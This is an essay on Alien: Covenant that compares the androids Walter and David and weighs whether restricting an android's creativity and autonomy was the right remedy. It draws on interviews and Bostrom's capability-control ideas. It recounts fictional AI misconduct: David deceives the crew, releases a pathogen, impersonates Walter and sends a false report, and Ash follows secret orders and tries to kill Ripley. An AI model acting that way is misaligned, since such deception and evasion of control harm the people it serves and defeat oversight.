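# Walter and David in Alien: Covenant: a fictional android redesigned to be less autonomous

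## The two androids and what the company changed

Walter and David are two androids in *Alien: Covenant* (2017), Ridley Scott's sequel to *Prometheus* (2012) and the sixth film in the *Alien* series. The films' word for an android is "synthetic", meaning an artificial person that a company builds to serve people. David is a David 8 model and appears in both films, while Walter is a later model, Walter One, and appears only in *Alien: Covenant*. Michael Fassbender plays both, so they have the same face, but Walter has an American accent and David a British one.

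The manufacturer made Walter less independent than David. People had found David disturbingly human, so the company left out the ability to create and toned down the personality. It is hard to say whether this was a good idea. David is the villain of the film, which suggests that the company had reason to worry, but Walter fails to stop him. Most of the published comment on the redesign comes from press interviews and film essays, and AI researchers have no established debate about it.

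### The story

The film opens with Peter Weyland, the founder of the Weyland Corporation, activating his new android in a room full of famous works of art. The android looks at Michelangelo's statue of David and takes the name for himself. Weyland tells him that the two of them will one day find out who created humankind. David replies that he is looking at his creator, and that Weyland will die but David will not. Weyland orders him to bring the tea. Film Colossus' *Literary analysis of Alien: Covenant's themes and meaning* treats the order as Weyland's way of putting the android back in his place.

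In *Prometheus*, Weyland takes David on an expedition to find the Engineers, the extraterrestrials who made human beings. After an Engineer kills Weyland, David has no master. He leaves in an alien ship with the archaeologist Elizabeth Shaw.

The main story of *Alien: Covenant* takes place in 2104, which Philosophy Now's *Alien Covenant* counts as eleven years later. Walter looks after the colony ship Covenant while its crew and some 2,000 colonists sleep on the way to the planet Origae-6. A shockwave from a nearby star kills 47 people, including the captain, and Walter wakes the crew. They pick up a human voice from an uncharted planet, and the new captain, Christopher Oram, decides to investigate. On the surface, creatures burst out of two infected crew members and attack the rest. Walter loses a hand while shielding Daniels, the head of terraforming. David scares the creatures away with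 a flare and leads the survivors to a ruined city, where he takes a particular interest in Walter, the newer model.

### The flute scene

Walter explains the redesign to David in the ruins, while David is teaching him to play the flute. This is the film's fullest account of what the company did and why, so it matters who says what, and writers on the film disagree about one important line.

In the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the film, *Alien: Covenant*, Walter tells David "You're not allowed to create", and then "You make people uncomfortable." If that were right, David would be the restricted android instead of Walter. Film Colossus attributes the line about creating to David, who is talking about Walter. The soundtrack transcript for a clip of the scene, Dailymotion's *Alien 6* (2024), has nearly the same words in the same order but doesn't name the speakers.

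The order of the lines shows that David speaks the disputed words and that Walter is the android under the ban. Just before those words, one android describes himself as "more attentive and efficient than every previous model" and adds that he superseded the others in every way, "but". Only the later model, Walter, could say this. In the transcript, the other android repeats the "but" and finishes the sentence: "you are not allowed to create". The encyclopedia's second quotation resembles something Walter says to David a few lines later. The entry seems to combine two speakers' lines.

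The conversation begins with Weyland. David says he was with him when he died, and Walter asks what he was like. "He was human," David answers, and "entirely unworthy of his creation." David says he pitied him at the end. Then Walter plays, and David is delighted and tells him, "You have symphonies in you, brother." Walter responds by describing what he was designed to do, and David adds that Walter may not create "even a simple tune", which David says he would find frustrating.

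"You disturbed people," Walter tells David, who begs his pardon. Walter explains that David was "too human" and "too idiosyncratic", and that he thought for himself. This made people uncomfortable, so the company "made the following models with fewer complications." David suggests that this means more like machines, and Walter supposes that it does. The clip has one further reply, "I'm not surprised", which is presumably David's.

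Walter's only complaint in this exchange is that David made people uneasy. Nobody accuses David of having hurt anyone, and the film mentions no inquiry, accident or fault behind the new design. The tie-in fiction adds a motive closer to safety engineering. According to BreezeWiki, a mirror of a fan-written encyclopedia of the series, the novel *Alien: Covenant – Origins* describes how the Weyland Corporation failed after Prometheus vanished with David aboard, and how its successor, Weyland-Yutani, tried not to rush the new model as Weyland had rushed David. The head of the department, Loess Steinmetz, kept putting off Walter's approval because he worried that Walter had inherited neural linkages from the David series, and with them perhaps the flaws of the unit that went out on Prometheus. He bargained for one more week to deal with the problem.

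David's word "allowed" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Walter is unable to compose a tune, or that he has the ability but his programming blocks it. David's praise suggests that he believes Walter has the talent. Film Colossus observes that Walter learns quickly and seems to play spontaneously, but David is instructing him and controlling the fingering, so the scene is weak evidence that he can compose. In the novelization, as BreezeWiki summarises it, Walter takes the flute back to Daniels, tries an original piece, dislikes the result, and on a second attempt manages a melody that sends her to sleep. Walter therefore has some ability to create in the book, whatever his makers intended, but the film leaves the question open.

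### What Walter lost and what he gained

The only ability the characters explicitly say Walter lost in the redesign is the ability to create even trivial things. David composes, draws and, as the crew find out, breeds new organisms, while Walter does none of this in the film.

The company also reduced what Walter calls idiosyncrasy, the quirks and opinions that made David seem like a particular person. Reviewers usually describe this as a loss of emotion. Christianity Today's *In Alien: Covenant, March of Progress Ends in Death* (2017), for example, describes Walter revealing that his makers programmed him to be less "human" because David's line showed too much feeling. Nobody uses the word "emotion" in the flute scene, though, and elsewhere the film is ambiguous about whether Walter has emotions. When David asks what made Walter sacrifice a hand for Daniels, if not love, Walter answers "Duty."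 However, Film Colossus points out that Walter repeatedly attributes his emotional responses to programming, and that Daniels tells him they are genuine. Walter shows less feeling than David, but he may still have some.

The wiki mirrored on BreezeWiki describes Walter as far less free-thinking than David and more obedient to his crew, which fits his behaviour throughout the film.

In other respects Walter is the better machine. He describes himself as more attentive and efficient than any earlier model, and the films show at least one improvement, which is that he can repair himself. In *Prometheus* an Engineer tears off David's head, and David needs Shaw to put it back on. In *Alien: Covenant* David shuts Walter down by driving the flute into his neck and leaves him for dead, but Walter restarts, repairs himself and catches up. "There have been a few updates since your day," he tells David.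 Walter has the upper hand for some time in the fight that follows, but David wins by using a distraction and a knife.

The company left Walter's general intelligence intact. He explains to the crew what hit the ship, traces the mysterious transmission to its source and tests the planet's air and water. Later he works out for himself that David released the pathogen on purpose. He also corrects David for attributing Shelley's poem "Ozymandias" to Byron. If "thinking for yourself" was among the complications the company wanted to remove, it cannot have meant reasoning in general, because Walter reasons well and sometimes better than David. *COVER STORY*, M2 Magazine's profile of Fassbender, aptly describes Walter as "an emotionally neutered but enhanced version" of David.

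### Selling Walter

The studio, Twentieth Century Fox, introduced Walter to the public two months before the film opened, in a mock advertisement titled "Meet Walter" with the slogan "Created to serve". It made the short with a real sponsor, the chip company Advanced Micro Devices (AMD). According to the press release, which the advertising magazine *shots* ran as *Twentieth Century Fox And AMD Partner On "Alien: Covenant"*, Ridley Scott and the agency 3AM conceived the short and Luke Scott directed it. In the advertisement, the fictional company Weyland-Yutani makes Walter, and AMD's Ryzen and Radeon processors supply his intelligence. As Howell describes it in *Meet Walter*, a torso lies on a laboratory table while technicians attach the head and pump in fluids. After a while they lift off a cover, and Walter wakes and introduces himself.

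The advertisement directed viewers to MeetWalter.com, which had a longer sales pitch. Fans have preserved the text on Fandom, a wiki host. According to the pitch, Walter has "no emotional needs", but his makers engineered him to perceive the full range of human feeling and satisfy his owner's every want. He can observe, analyse and predict, so that his owner avoids trouble. He also has a "regenerative shell" and receives automatic updates, which is consistent with what he later tells David about himself.

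In the campaign, Weyland-Yutani also offered each customer a personalised android. The company would analyse the buyer's personality and biometric markers, calibrate a unit to match, and issue a "Certificate of Imprint" confirming that this Walter served that buyer alone. Britt called this fine-tuning new for robots in the *Alien* universe in an article for the magazine Inverse, *'Alien: Covenant' Pulls a 'Westworld' in New "Meet Walter" Video*.

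The offer of a "unique personality configuration" is compatible with the flute scene, and with the company's removal of David's idiosyncrasies, if what matters is where the personality comes from. David's quirks were his own and nobody had ordered them, whereas a Walter's would follow from the buyer's profile. A similar 2012 campaign for David promoted an android that could reproduce human emotions without ethical limits or distress of its own. Five years later the studio was selling an android that read its owner's feelings and had no competing needs.

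One part of the pitch contradicts the film. The list of available units on Fandom includes a Sculptor and an Architect, but an android that isn't allowed to make up a simple tune could hardly work as a sculptor, unless he only carried out other people's designs. The most likely explanation is that whoever wrote the list was thinking about marketing rather than the script. Where the two conflict, the film is the better guide to what Walter can do.

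In interviews from the same months, Fassbender gave the same reason as the film for the company's redesign, but put more weight on emotion. He told Entertainment Weekly that he wanted Walter to be "Spock-like", after the logical half-Vulcan officer in *Star Trek*, and "devoid of human characteristics or emotional contents". A longer version of the remark in We Got This Covered includes his wish for "a blank canvas one can project things upon." In another interview, *Michael Fassbender talks his new Alien: Covenant robot Walter*, he described David as a sort of prototype whose human elements disturbed people, and Walter as "much more of a servant without the ego".

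He was less consistent about how David became so human. In the Spock interview he spoke of emotional content that someone had programmed into David. He told M2 Magazine that David's programming had allowed him to "develop human personality traits that freaked people out". The company could delete a personality it had programmed, but if David's grew out of experience, the company would have to remove the capacity to develop one, which is closer to what Walter describes in the flute scene. An actor's press remarks don't establish which version is true of the fictional company, but they are good evidence of how he meant Walter to come across.

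### Autonomy, capability restriction and disposition

It helps to have separate words for the things the company altered, since the film has only "complications" for all of them.

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine sets its own goals and acts on its own judgement. David has a great deal of it by the time the Covenant arrives. Weyland is dead, nobody gives David orders, and he has chosen his own project, creating new life. Walter's goals come with his job, which is to look after the ship and the people in it. He still uses his own judgement about how to do that, as when he steps between Daniels and the creature without being told to. The company reduced his freedom to set goals much more than his freedom to decide how to pursue them.

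Capability restriction means making a machine safer by leaving out or weakening an ability it would otherwise have. The ban on creating is the clearest example, at least if it works by removing the ability. Such a restriction should hold whatever the machine wants, so Walter would still be unable to write a song even if he came to despise his crew.

Both androids are strong enough to kill a person or carry one to safety, but they differ in disposition, meaning what they are inclined to do with their abilities. Walter is inclined to protect people, and he refuses David's invitation to join him. David has come to regard humans as unworthy of their creations.

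The redesign restricted Walter's capabilities by removing creativity and changed his disposition by making him more obedient. Emotion involves both capability and disposition, because Walter can still read other people's feelings but has lost, or at least hides, the needs that might give him purposes of his own. The company made all these changes in the same model line, and the film shows only one Walter, so a viewer cannot tell which of them accounts for his good conduct.

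## The case for restricting the android

The simplest argument for the redesign is that Walter behaves better than David. People depend on both androids, but David uses the crew's trust to find hosts for his creatures, while Walter uses his strength to keep the crew alive. A defender of the company can say that the redesign removed what made David dangerous and kept what customers needed.

### Walter's conduct in the film

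Walter keeps protecting people even after David disables him. According to the SF Encyclopedia, he reactivates himself and distracts David long enough for Daniels to escape. Nobody orders him to, and by then he knows what David can do to him.

Walter's judgement is also sound. In the ruined city, David recites lines from "Ozymandias", a sonnet about the shattered statue of a king whose works have vanished, and attributes it to Byron. Walter doesn't correct him at first. Later, when they are alone, he asks David who wrote the poem. David says Byron again, and Walter tells him it was Shelley, adding that one wrong note eventually destroys the whole symphony. Walter takes the mistake as a sign that something has gone wrong in David that David hasn't noticed.

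In the same conversation, Walter works out what happened to the Engineers. David has told the crew that the pathogen escaped by accident when he and Shaw arrived. Walter says David released it deliberately, and David doesn't deny it. He answers that neither he nor Walter was made to serve, and that humans are a dying species that doesn't deserve a second start. When Walter points out that humans created them both, David replies, "Even the monkeys stood upright at some point." The Physics Today review quotes this line and treats whether improvement makes past models obsolete as one of the film's big questions. David assumes that it does and that humans are the past model, though by that reasoning Walter could call David obsolete.

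Walter turns David down and says he can't let him leave the planet. This is a fairly demanding test of loyalty, because the offer comes from the only other android Walter has met, who has praised his playing and called him brother, and no human is there to hear the answer. If Walter were loyal only because his owners might be watching, this would be the time to change sides.

The restriction seems to have weakened Walter very little as a guardian. Howell quotes a fan wiki's description of the series' androids as able to reason and offer opinions, and Walter plainly can do both.

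### What David did with his freedom

The other half of the argument is David's record. Howard (2026) writes in *Ridley Scott's Third Alien Prequel Will Focus On David* that David travelled to the Engineers' homeworld, killed everyone there, and spent the following years experimenting on the remaining life and on Shaw. David then lured Captain Oram to one of his eggs, and the creature that grew inside Oram killed him.

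Matthew Loftus, a family doctor who reviewed the film for Christianity Today, concludes that David "proves their creators right". In his reading, David's creative inclinations led him to massacre the Engineers and experiment on Shaw in pursuit of a "perfect creature". This ties the killings to the ability that the company later withheld from Walter, since David would have needed no hosts if he had not wanted to make new life.

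Loftus's main subject, however, is medicine that treats human bodies as material to perfect, rather than AI safety. He sees David as an image of human technological ambition. When he says the makers were right, he means that David turned out to be as disturbing as they feared. He doesn't argue that an android without creativity would be safe.

The argument from David's record also has a gap. Releasing the pathogen over a city took no creativity, and Walter would have been physically capable of it but had no reason to do it. The film doesn't establish that leaving out the ability to create also removes the wish to create, and a person who can't sing may still want to. Walter's refusal is therefore better evidence for the redesign as a whole, including the greater obedience, than for the ban on creating alone.

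### Warnings from the director and the cast

In 2017, several of the film's makers described it as a warning about real AI. Scott told Space.com that HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), had inspired David. He said that audiences in the 1960s didn't connect a computer with "a free-thinking entity that makes decisions for you" (*Artificial Intelligence Goes Rogue in 'Alien: Covenant'*, 2017). That phrase is close to Walter's complaint that David thought for himself.

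Scott nevertheless wanted people to develop AI. He told Space.com that it could do ten years of work in a month and might, for example, find cures for cancer and Ebola. "You can't put a lid on it," he said, but people had to be "really sensible" about how they controlled it. Part of his fear was that the technology would reach "the countries that should not have it". That fear is about who owns the machine, so making it as obedient as Walter would do nothing to reduce it, and a hostile government would probably prefer a Walter to a David.

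Scott described the danger more generally in an Associated Press story, which also ran in the Observer-Reporter as *Killer artificial intelligence back in 'Covenant'*. He said the danger starts when people use something smarter than they are. He thought inventors would always want to go "the whole nine yards", like the mad professor whose creation outgrows him. Bloody Disgusting's *Ridley Scott Talks Artificial Intelligence in 'Alien: Covenant' Featurette* (2017) drew a similar warning, to be careful whom you create, from a video that Scott and his son Luke made with the magazine Wired.

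Katherine Waterston, who plays Daniels, told Space.com that anyone developing things that can become more intelligent than their creators is "in trouble". She also cited Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's remark about humans ending up as the robots' family pets, and said she was glad the film highlighted the concern.

These remarks support caution about AI, but they do not fit the company's remedy well. Scott and Waterston worried about machines that are cleverer than people, and Walter is at least as clever as David. If intelligence alone were the danger, the redesign would not have reduced it. The redesign makes sense only if intelligence becomes dangerous when a machine also has purposes of its own. Neither Scott nor Waterston stated that assumption, but the film supports it, because Walter's intelligence threatens nobody.

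Billy Crudup, who plays Oram, offered a remedy in what sounds like a joke. "Can't you just program them [to] not resent us?" he asked Space.com, and he suggested that engineers "unplug that resentment algorithm". The company restricted Walter's creativity, but Crudup's proposal would remove only the resentment, so David could go on composing and drawing without despising the people around him. The proposal assumes that engineers could find the resentment in one place, which may not be true if it grew out of years of serving a man like Weyland.

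Scott also had a commercial reason to praise Walter. In the press release for the AMD campaign, which shots published, he said that Walter brought to life "the incredible potential of AI". He was presenting one android as a danger and the other as a promise in the same season. That fits the case for restriction well, although a statement thanking a chip company for its partnership isn't much evidence of what he believed.

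By the end of that year, Scott wanted to make AI the centre of the series. /Film's *Ridley Scott's Unmade Alien Sequel Leaves A Brutal Hole* quotes his remark to Entertainment Weekly that AI was becoming "much more dangerous and therefore more interesting." He cited a Facebook experiment in which two AIs had supposedly invented a language nobody could decipher, forcing researchers to switch them off. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that this wasn't exactly what happened. Scott was a worried storyteller looking for a good plot, and he had no special knowledge of the technology.

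### What Scott said in 2026

In August 2026, while promoting his film *The Dog Stars*, Scott told Emily Zemler of the Los Angeles Times that a third prequel would follow David as he creates a "brave new world for himself". The A.V. Club's *Ridley Scott says a sequel to Alien: Covenant is in the works* quotes him as adding, "AIs can go off. And if they do, it's like a bomb."

Gizmodo's *Ridley Scott Is Still Working on an 'Alien: Covenant' Sequel* and Slashdot's *What's 88-year-old Ridley Scott Doing Now?* (2026) both describe David as a malfunctioning AI in their accounts of the interview, but neither attributes the word "malfunctioning" to Scott. Whether David malfunctioned affects whether the redesign was justified. If he was a faulty unit, the company needed better testing and repairs, and it had no reason to restrict every later android. If he worked as designed and his freedom led him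 to murder, the design had a problem, and changing the whole model line was a reasonable response.

Scott's other remarks from that month suggest that David has had a breakdown. He told the French outlet AlloCiné that David "now thinks he's Ozymandias", and tbreak reports that Scott circled a finger beside his head as he said it. So David, who credited the poem to the wrong man, now imagines himself as the king in it, apparently without noticing that only a broken statue remains of the king's works.

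The same interview contains the best reason he has given for restricting a machine in advance. In the version Slashdot reproduces, he said that by the time people discover an AI is "off the rails" it is too late, because it could switch off every digital thing in the world. People could safely build a machine with all its abilities and correct it when it misbehaved only if they could spot the danger early. Otherwise, they have to decide beforehand what it must not be able to do. Events in the film support his point. Oram learns what David is making only when he is standing over the egg, and Daniels realises that David has taken Walter's place only as he seals her into hypersleep.

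Scott also spoke to the Los Angeles Times about whether AI can create. According to Howard, he said that a script written by an AI would probably just be "a melange of millions of other scripts", but that the danger is that it will "pass that point and become smarter than we are." He treats originality as a sign that a machine is escaping human control, roughly as Walter's makers did. He gave no reason for linking the two, and a machine could presumably write a brilliant, original script while doing everything else that people asked of it.

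*Ridley Scott Warns We 'Can't Trust' AI Leaders to Protect the World* (Loving, 2026) reports on a conversation between Scott, the astronomer Garik Israelian and Brian May of the band Queen. Scott said that an AI with access to the electrical system could control the world, and that the leaders of AI companies couldn't be trusted to protect people from such dangers. Loving contrasts this with his earlier call for filmmakers to "embrace AI". Distrust of the makers complicates the case for Walter's restrictions, because somebody has to choose them, and in the film they are chosen by a company that wants to sell androids.

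### Tyson's objection

The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson thought the worry was misplaced. "I'm completely fearless of AI," he said in the Associated Press story. He argued that people have been building machines to replace human labour since the Industrial Revolution, and that computers were outsmarting people even before IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He called androids "completely pointless", because the human body isn't very good at anything, so engineers have no reason to copy it. The robots that weld cars, for example, look like machines. He made an exception for sex robots, but doubted that they would take over the world.

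He is probably right that most useful robots won't look human, but the danger doesn't depend on their shape. HAL has no body and still kills most of his crew. David committed his worst crime by releasing a weapon from a ship, which a computer at the controls could also have done. The AI that Scott imagined in 2026 would attack through the power supply. David's human face matters mainly at the end, when he needs to pass for Walter.

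Tyson's second argument was that scientists don't understand their own consciousness, so he couldn't see how they would program it into a machine that then decided humans shouldn't exist. But a machine can pursue a harmful goal without being conscious, much as a chess program can corner a king without wanting to win. Engineers also sometimes build systems they don't understand. CNRS News' *Will the Androids from the Alien Saga Exist in 2093?* (2019) describes systems that learn from examples as "black boxes", because nobody knows which features of the examples they rely on.

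His historical examples support the company's side. A welding robot is far more restricted than Walter. It does one job, has no goals beyond that job, and has never given anyone reason to fear a rebellion. Its record can therefore reassure us only about machines with narrow abilities.

As a last resort, Tyson proposed using a gun. "This is America," he said. "I can shoot the robot." In *Alien: Covenant*, Oram points a gun at David and demands to know what is going on, but when David offers to show him, Oram follows him down to the eggs.

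### How realistic the androids are

Frédéric Landragin, a linguist at the French research organisation CNRS, works on dialogue between humans and machines and co-wrote a book on art and science in the *Alien* films. He told CNRS News in September 2019 that a machine with emotions and personal goals that could pass for human was "totally fanciful today".

He thought even the androids' conversation was far out of reach. No real robot could chat, argue and give opinions as Ash does in the first *Alien* film, and even Mother, the ship's computer that answers typed questions, far surpassed the talking machines of 2019. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa worked from keywords and had no access to meaning. He cited a test in which a machine must decide what "it" refers to in sentences such as "the pram doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big". The best systems got 60 per cent right,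 little better than chance. He expected a fairly good replacement for keyword systems to take at least another ten years.

It took about three. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, resolve that sort of ambiguity easily, and argue a point at length. When the interviewer asked whether an android would speak like David by 2093, Landragin said he had "absolutely no idea". An artificial body that passes for human is still fiction, but conversation matters more to the safety argument, because David uses persuasion rather than force to get Oram to lean over the egg.

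Landragin also called David "every bit the mad scientist", who tests ways of incubating aliens at random, with no research protocol, "let alone ethics". In this account, David can create but follows none of the rules that human researchers work under. Walter's makers dealt with the problem by building him without the ability to create.

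## The case that the restriction was the wrong remedy

Critics have written about servitude and creation in *Alien: Covenant*, and their readings give one reason to think the company treated the wrong problem. Three more objections come from the films' plots rather than from published criticism: the company acted on a complaint that David made people uncomfortable, obedient androids in the series also kill people, and a safer new model did nothing about the David already in space.

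### A complaint about comfort

In the flute scene, Walter explains the restriction by saying that David disturbed people. A company that hears this from its customers learns that the product is unpopular, but not that it is dangerous, and has no reason to expect that the changes customers like will also prevent killings. It is also hard to see how the ability to write a tune made anyone uneasy.

The company had already given David a human form to put people at ease. In HeyUGuys' *Prometheus writer Damon Lindelof talks Engineers, Alien family tree, the sequels*, Lindelof, who wrote *Prometheus* with Jon Spaihts, paraphrased a line in which David says people made him look like them "because it makes you more comfortable". The company then found that David was too human for people and made Walter less so.

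The company had milder ways to deal with the unease. In an interview for SlashGear's *Prometheus*, Lindelof mentioned the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at something that imitates human behaviour and gets it slightly wrong. If that was the trouble with David, plainer manners would have been enough, and the company already sold him with a setting for them. *What David8 is made of and what he can do* (Svanya, 2012), a fan forum post, reproduces the David 8 sales text from the fictional company's website, which offers a neutral state in which David responds by logic alone, without emotional engagement.

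Some of the unease may also have been prejudice. In *Prometheus*, the archaeologist Charlie Holloway treats David with contempt. Logan Marshall-Green, who plays Holloway, said in io9's *All of Your Lingering Prometheus Questions, Answered!* that he had wanted to show "racism or bigotry towards androids". Complaints from people like Holloway would be poor evidence of a fault in David.

The best reply is that people can sense a real fault before they can name it. David watches Shaw's dreams while she sleeps, and later suggests to her that all children want their parents dead. By then he has already infected Holloway, so anyone who found him disturbing was right. Unease is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor test of safety because a dangerous android can put people at ease. At the end of *Alien: Covenant*, David copies Walter's voice and manner, and Daniels is comfortable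 with him until she is lying in her sleep pod.

### Killing under orders

The company also made Walter more obedient, which helps only if the orders are good. In *Prometheus*, the expedition finds dead Engineers and a store of cylinders that ooze a black liquid, and David secretly takes one back to the ship. He then talks over a headset to Weyland, who is in cryosleep, and gets the instruction to "try harder". David asks Holloway what he would do to get his answers, and when Holloway says he would do anything, David gives him a drink containing a drop of the liquid. Holloway sleeps with Shaw and then falls ill, and the mission director burns him to death at his own urging. Shaw has to use a surgical machine to remove the creature growing inside her.

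Lindelof, one of the writers of *Prometheus*, attributed the poisoning to David's orders. "That's his programming," he told io9. He imagined Weyland asking what would happen if the substance got inside a person, and David going to find out. Beames's *Prometheus Secrets Revealed by Screenwriter!* quotes an email in which Lindelof supposes that something in that talk "very specifically directed" David to spike the champagne. Lindelof worded both answers as guesses, since the audience doesn't hear the conversation. A defender of the redesign might say instead that David wanted to create life, which is the ability Walter's makers left out. Lindelof did speak to HeyUGuys of an android "fertilising" something the Engineers had invented, but he was describing the film's odd family tree and gave no motive for the poisoning.

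The creative motive makes more sense after the sequel. According to a review in the magazine Strange Horizons, *Alien: Covenant* lets viewers "back-project" jealous sabotage onto the scene, whereas in *Prometheus* David merely seems to feel left out. He may have had both motives, since an android can follow an order and also enjoy the experiment.

Lindelof said that Holloway's answer "basically overrides" David's ethical programming. On this account, David had a rule against harming people, and a remark from a man who had been drinking was enough to cancel it. More obedience would not fix that fault and could make it worse. Lindelof thought David didn't realise he was poisoning Holloway, while Marshall-Green thought David understood that he would have to sacrifice a life. In both versions, David is gathering information for Weyland.

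The advertising for David 8 suggests that the company wanted an android who would spike a drink on his employer's behalf. According to the text Svanya copied, he will perform any task "without question or resistance" and won't flinch at a disturbing assignment. In a promotional video quoted in The List's *New Prometheus viral features Michael Fassbender as David*, David offers to carry out directives that humans might find "distressing" or "unethical". Advertisements can be a poor guide to a film, as the list of Walter's jobs showed, but this campaign was more closely connected to the script. SlashFilm's *Damon Lindelof Talks Candidly About 'Prometheus' Creation, Release And Reception* reports that Lindelof was one of the leading voices behind it.

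The same text promises "curiosity and self-motivation towards a final objective". The company was selling an android who would do anything he was told and work out for himself how to do it. With Walter it kept the obedience and reduced the independence, although the obedience had contributed at least as much to Holloway's death.

Ash, the science officer in *Alien* (1979), is a clearer case. He has secret orders that treat the crew as expendable and require him to bring the alien organism back for the company's weapons division. When a creature attaches itself to the crewman Kane, Ash breaks quarantine to let him back on board, apparently out of compassion. When Ripley, the ship's warrant officer, later discovers the orders, Ash tries to kill her. PopMatters' *An Android's Dream* calls trust the deadliest weapon in the series, because people break quarantine to save a colleague and the androids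 take advantage of it.

Ash comes from a different manufacturer, Hyperdyne Systems, and he has views of his own, since he admires the creature for having no conscience. But he still does what the company wants. His story takes place after Walter's, so a generation of more dutiful androids had not made the company's crews any safer from the company.

The destruction of the Engineers is the strongest evidence against this case. While Shaw lay in cryosleep, David flew their ship to the Engineers' home world. A crowd had gathered around a temple, and in Strange Horizons' reading, they thought their own people were coming home. David dropped the black liquid on them. It wiped out the planet's animal life and altered the plants, whose spores later infected the Covenant's landing party. Weyland was dead and nobody had ordered the attack. In *Advent*, a short Blu-ray epilogue transcribed by Film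 Colossus, David says he washed the world clean as a gift to Shaw.

David caused far more deaths as a free android than as an obedient one. An android can be dangerous under a bad master and more dangerous without one. Walter seems less likely to lose his master, because his duty is to a ship full of people instead of one old man. But nobody in the film orders Walter to hurt anyone, so his good conduct doesn't show what he would have done if Weyland had told him to "try harder".

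### The David who was still at large

Restricting a new model doesn't change the units already in use, and the ending of *Alien: Covenant* depends on this. Walter finds Shaw's dissected body and confronts David, who kisses him, disables him and then attacks Daniels. Walter recovers in time to intervene, but the film cuts away from the androids' fight as David reaches for a knife, and Film Colossus notes that viewers never see Walter die.

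An android who looks and sounds like Walter escapes with Daniels on a cargo lander. After the survivors kill the alien that has followed them, they return to the Covenant, where the ship's computer, Mother, warns of an unidentified life form. The android helps Daniels and the pilot, Tennessee, lure this second alien into the terraforming bay and flush it into space. He then puts Tennessee to sleep. As he is about to do the same to Daniels, she asks whether he will help her build her cabin. She had told Walter about the cabin by a lake, but this android doesn't know about it. She realises that he is David, and he puts her under. Then he coughs up two alien embryos and stores them beside the human ones. He sends a message under Walter's name reporting that a neutrino burst killed everyone in the crew except Daniels and Tennessee.

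Walter loses a fight, and, separately, the crew don't check which android has come back. Being able to compose or draw would not have changed the fight's outcome, so the defeat is weak evidence against the restriction. A stronger Walter, or a second one, might have won.

The failure to check would have mattered even if Walter had won, because Daniels would still have had only a familiar face, an American accent and a helpful manner as evidence of who he was. She could have tested him by asking about the cabin, which she had told Walter about. If she had asked at the door of the lander, David would have failed while she was still free to act. Mother detected the alien stowaway but raised no alarm about the android.

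The company is partly to blame for the confusion because it gave Walter the same face as David, which allowed David to replace him. A new face would have been a much smaller change than removing Walter's ability to create, and in this story it would have protected the crew better.

The reply is that the company could hardly recall an android who had vanished with his ship, and that making the next model safer was still sensible, just as a carmaker should fix the brakes on new cars even if it can't trace every old one. This is a good reply for the missing David. But the company had advertised David 8 as a product, so there were presumably others, and the film mentions no recall. The ending shows that the redesign was not enough by itself, which is a weaker criticism than calling it a mistake.

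### How the makers treat what they make

Several critics look for the fault in the relationship between the androids and their makers. Birth.Movies.Death's *Alien: Covenant Review* (2017) is the bluntest: "The devil exists, and we created him." It describes David as Frankenstein, Frankenstein's creature and Satan at once.

Stefan Bolea, writing in Philosophy Now, compares David's defiance of Weyland to the scene in *Frankenstein* where the creature declares himself his creator's master. He also mentions Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master comes to depend on the slave, who gains the stronger position. Bolea's main point is that Weyland will die. He argues that people would feel less need to play the "comedy of obedience" if they did not fear death, and David does not fear it.

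Bolea likens David to the angels, who were superior to humans but inclined to rebel, and Walter to the humans who came after them, who were more willing to serve because they were anxious and mortal. The comparison doesn't quite fit Walter, who serves even though he shows no more fear of death than David does. Bolea describes the upgrade as giving Walter more "reliability and fidelity", and he doesn't condemn it. His essay helps explain why David rebels, but it leaves open whether a company should build servants who won't rebel.

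Film Colossus treats the relationship between creators and creations as the film's main theme, and reads the urge to create as a wish to prove oneself equal to one's maker. If that is right, the ban on creating denies Walter the means of showing that he is anyone's equal. While posing as Walter, David says that "if we are kind, it will be a kind world", which the essay takes to imply that unkindness will produce an unkind one.

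Weyland was unkind to David, calling him his son and then sending him for tea. According to the sales text, David would never know love, grief or compassion, although he claims to have loved Shaw. PopMatters asks whether David is a helpless firstborn son or a trusted companion turned traitor, and says his performance suggests that being the helpless son "almost excuses" being the traitor.

David's treatment of Shaw counts against this view. She had repaired him, and he used her body for his experiments. He also killed a crowd of Engineers who had done nothing to him, although another Engineer had torn off his head. Bad treatment may explain why David despised Weyland, but it doesn't explain why he killed people who had treated him well or had never met him. Film Colossus calls the humans flawed but good and David "the devil". Better treatment might have prevented some of the harm, but the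 company would have been rash to rely on it alone.

These critics also treat the film as the androids' story. PopMatters says Scott treats the androids' conversations as the main event, and The New Republic says the film centers on Fassbender's android instead of its human heroine. For David, the redesign is another insult, because he learns from Walter that his makers saw what he valued most in himself and made sure no later android would have it.

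### Does Walter lose anything?

The New Republic says David sees Walter as a tragic victim whose life has no art. But David has loved Wagner since the day he woke up, and he is imagining how he himself would feel under the ban.

Spaihts gave a reason to doubt that Walter feels the same. He told SlashGear that living things had wants long before they could think, so people are wrong to expect a machine to start wanting things once it is clever enough. People will have to build desires into machines if they want machines to have them, he said. If Walter's makers left out the wish to create along with the ability, he would not miss creating music, just as people do not miss the magnetic sense that pigeons use to find their way home.

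The company took nothing from Walter by making him unable to compose, because there was never an earlier, creative Walter. His case therefore differs from that of a child whose parents raised her to have no interest in learning, which someone might cite to show that contentment doesn't settle the matter. That child has lost something, however happy she is, because she could have grown up curious and her parents prevented it. If the company did wrong in Walter's case, it was by making a person to order as a servant, and giving him the ability to compose would not have put that right.

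If Walter does want to create and his programming blocks him, he would be living with the frustration that David describes. The film only hints at this when Walter trails off at "but". The novelization gives better evidence, because there he dislikes his first tune and tries again, which he would hardly do if he didn't care how it sounded.

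## Where the readings part and what AI research adds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorts ways of controlling a powerful AI into two groups. Capability control limits what the system can do, and motivation selection shapes its goals. One form of capability control is "stunting", in which the builders weaken the system's intellect, for instance by running it on slow hardware, or restrict the information it receives. Bostrom warns that a lightly stunted system may still be intelligent enough to do harm, while a heavily stunted one isn't much use. He regards capability control as a temporary help at best, and thinks builders will eventually have to give the system the right goals.

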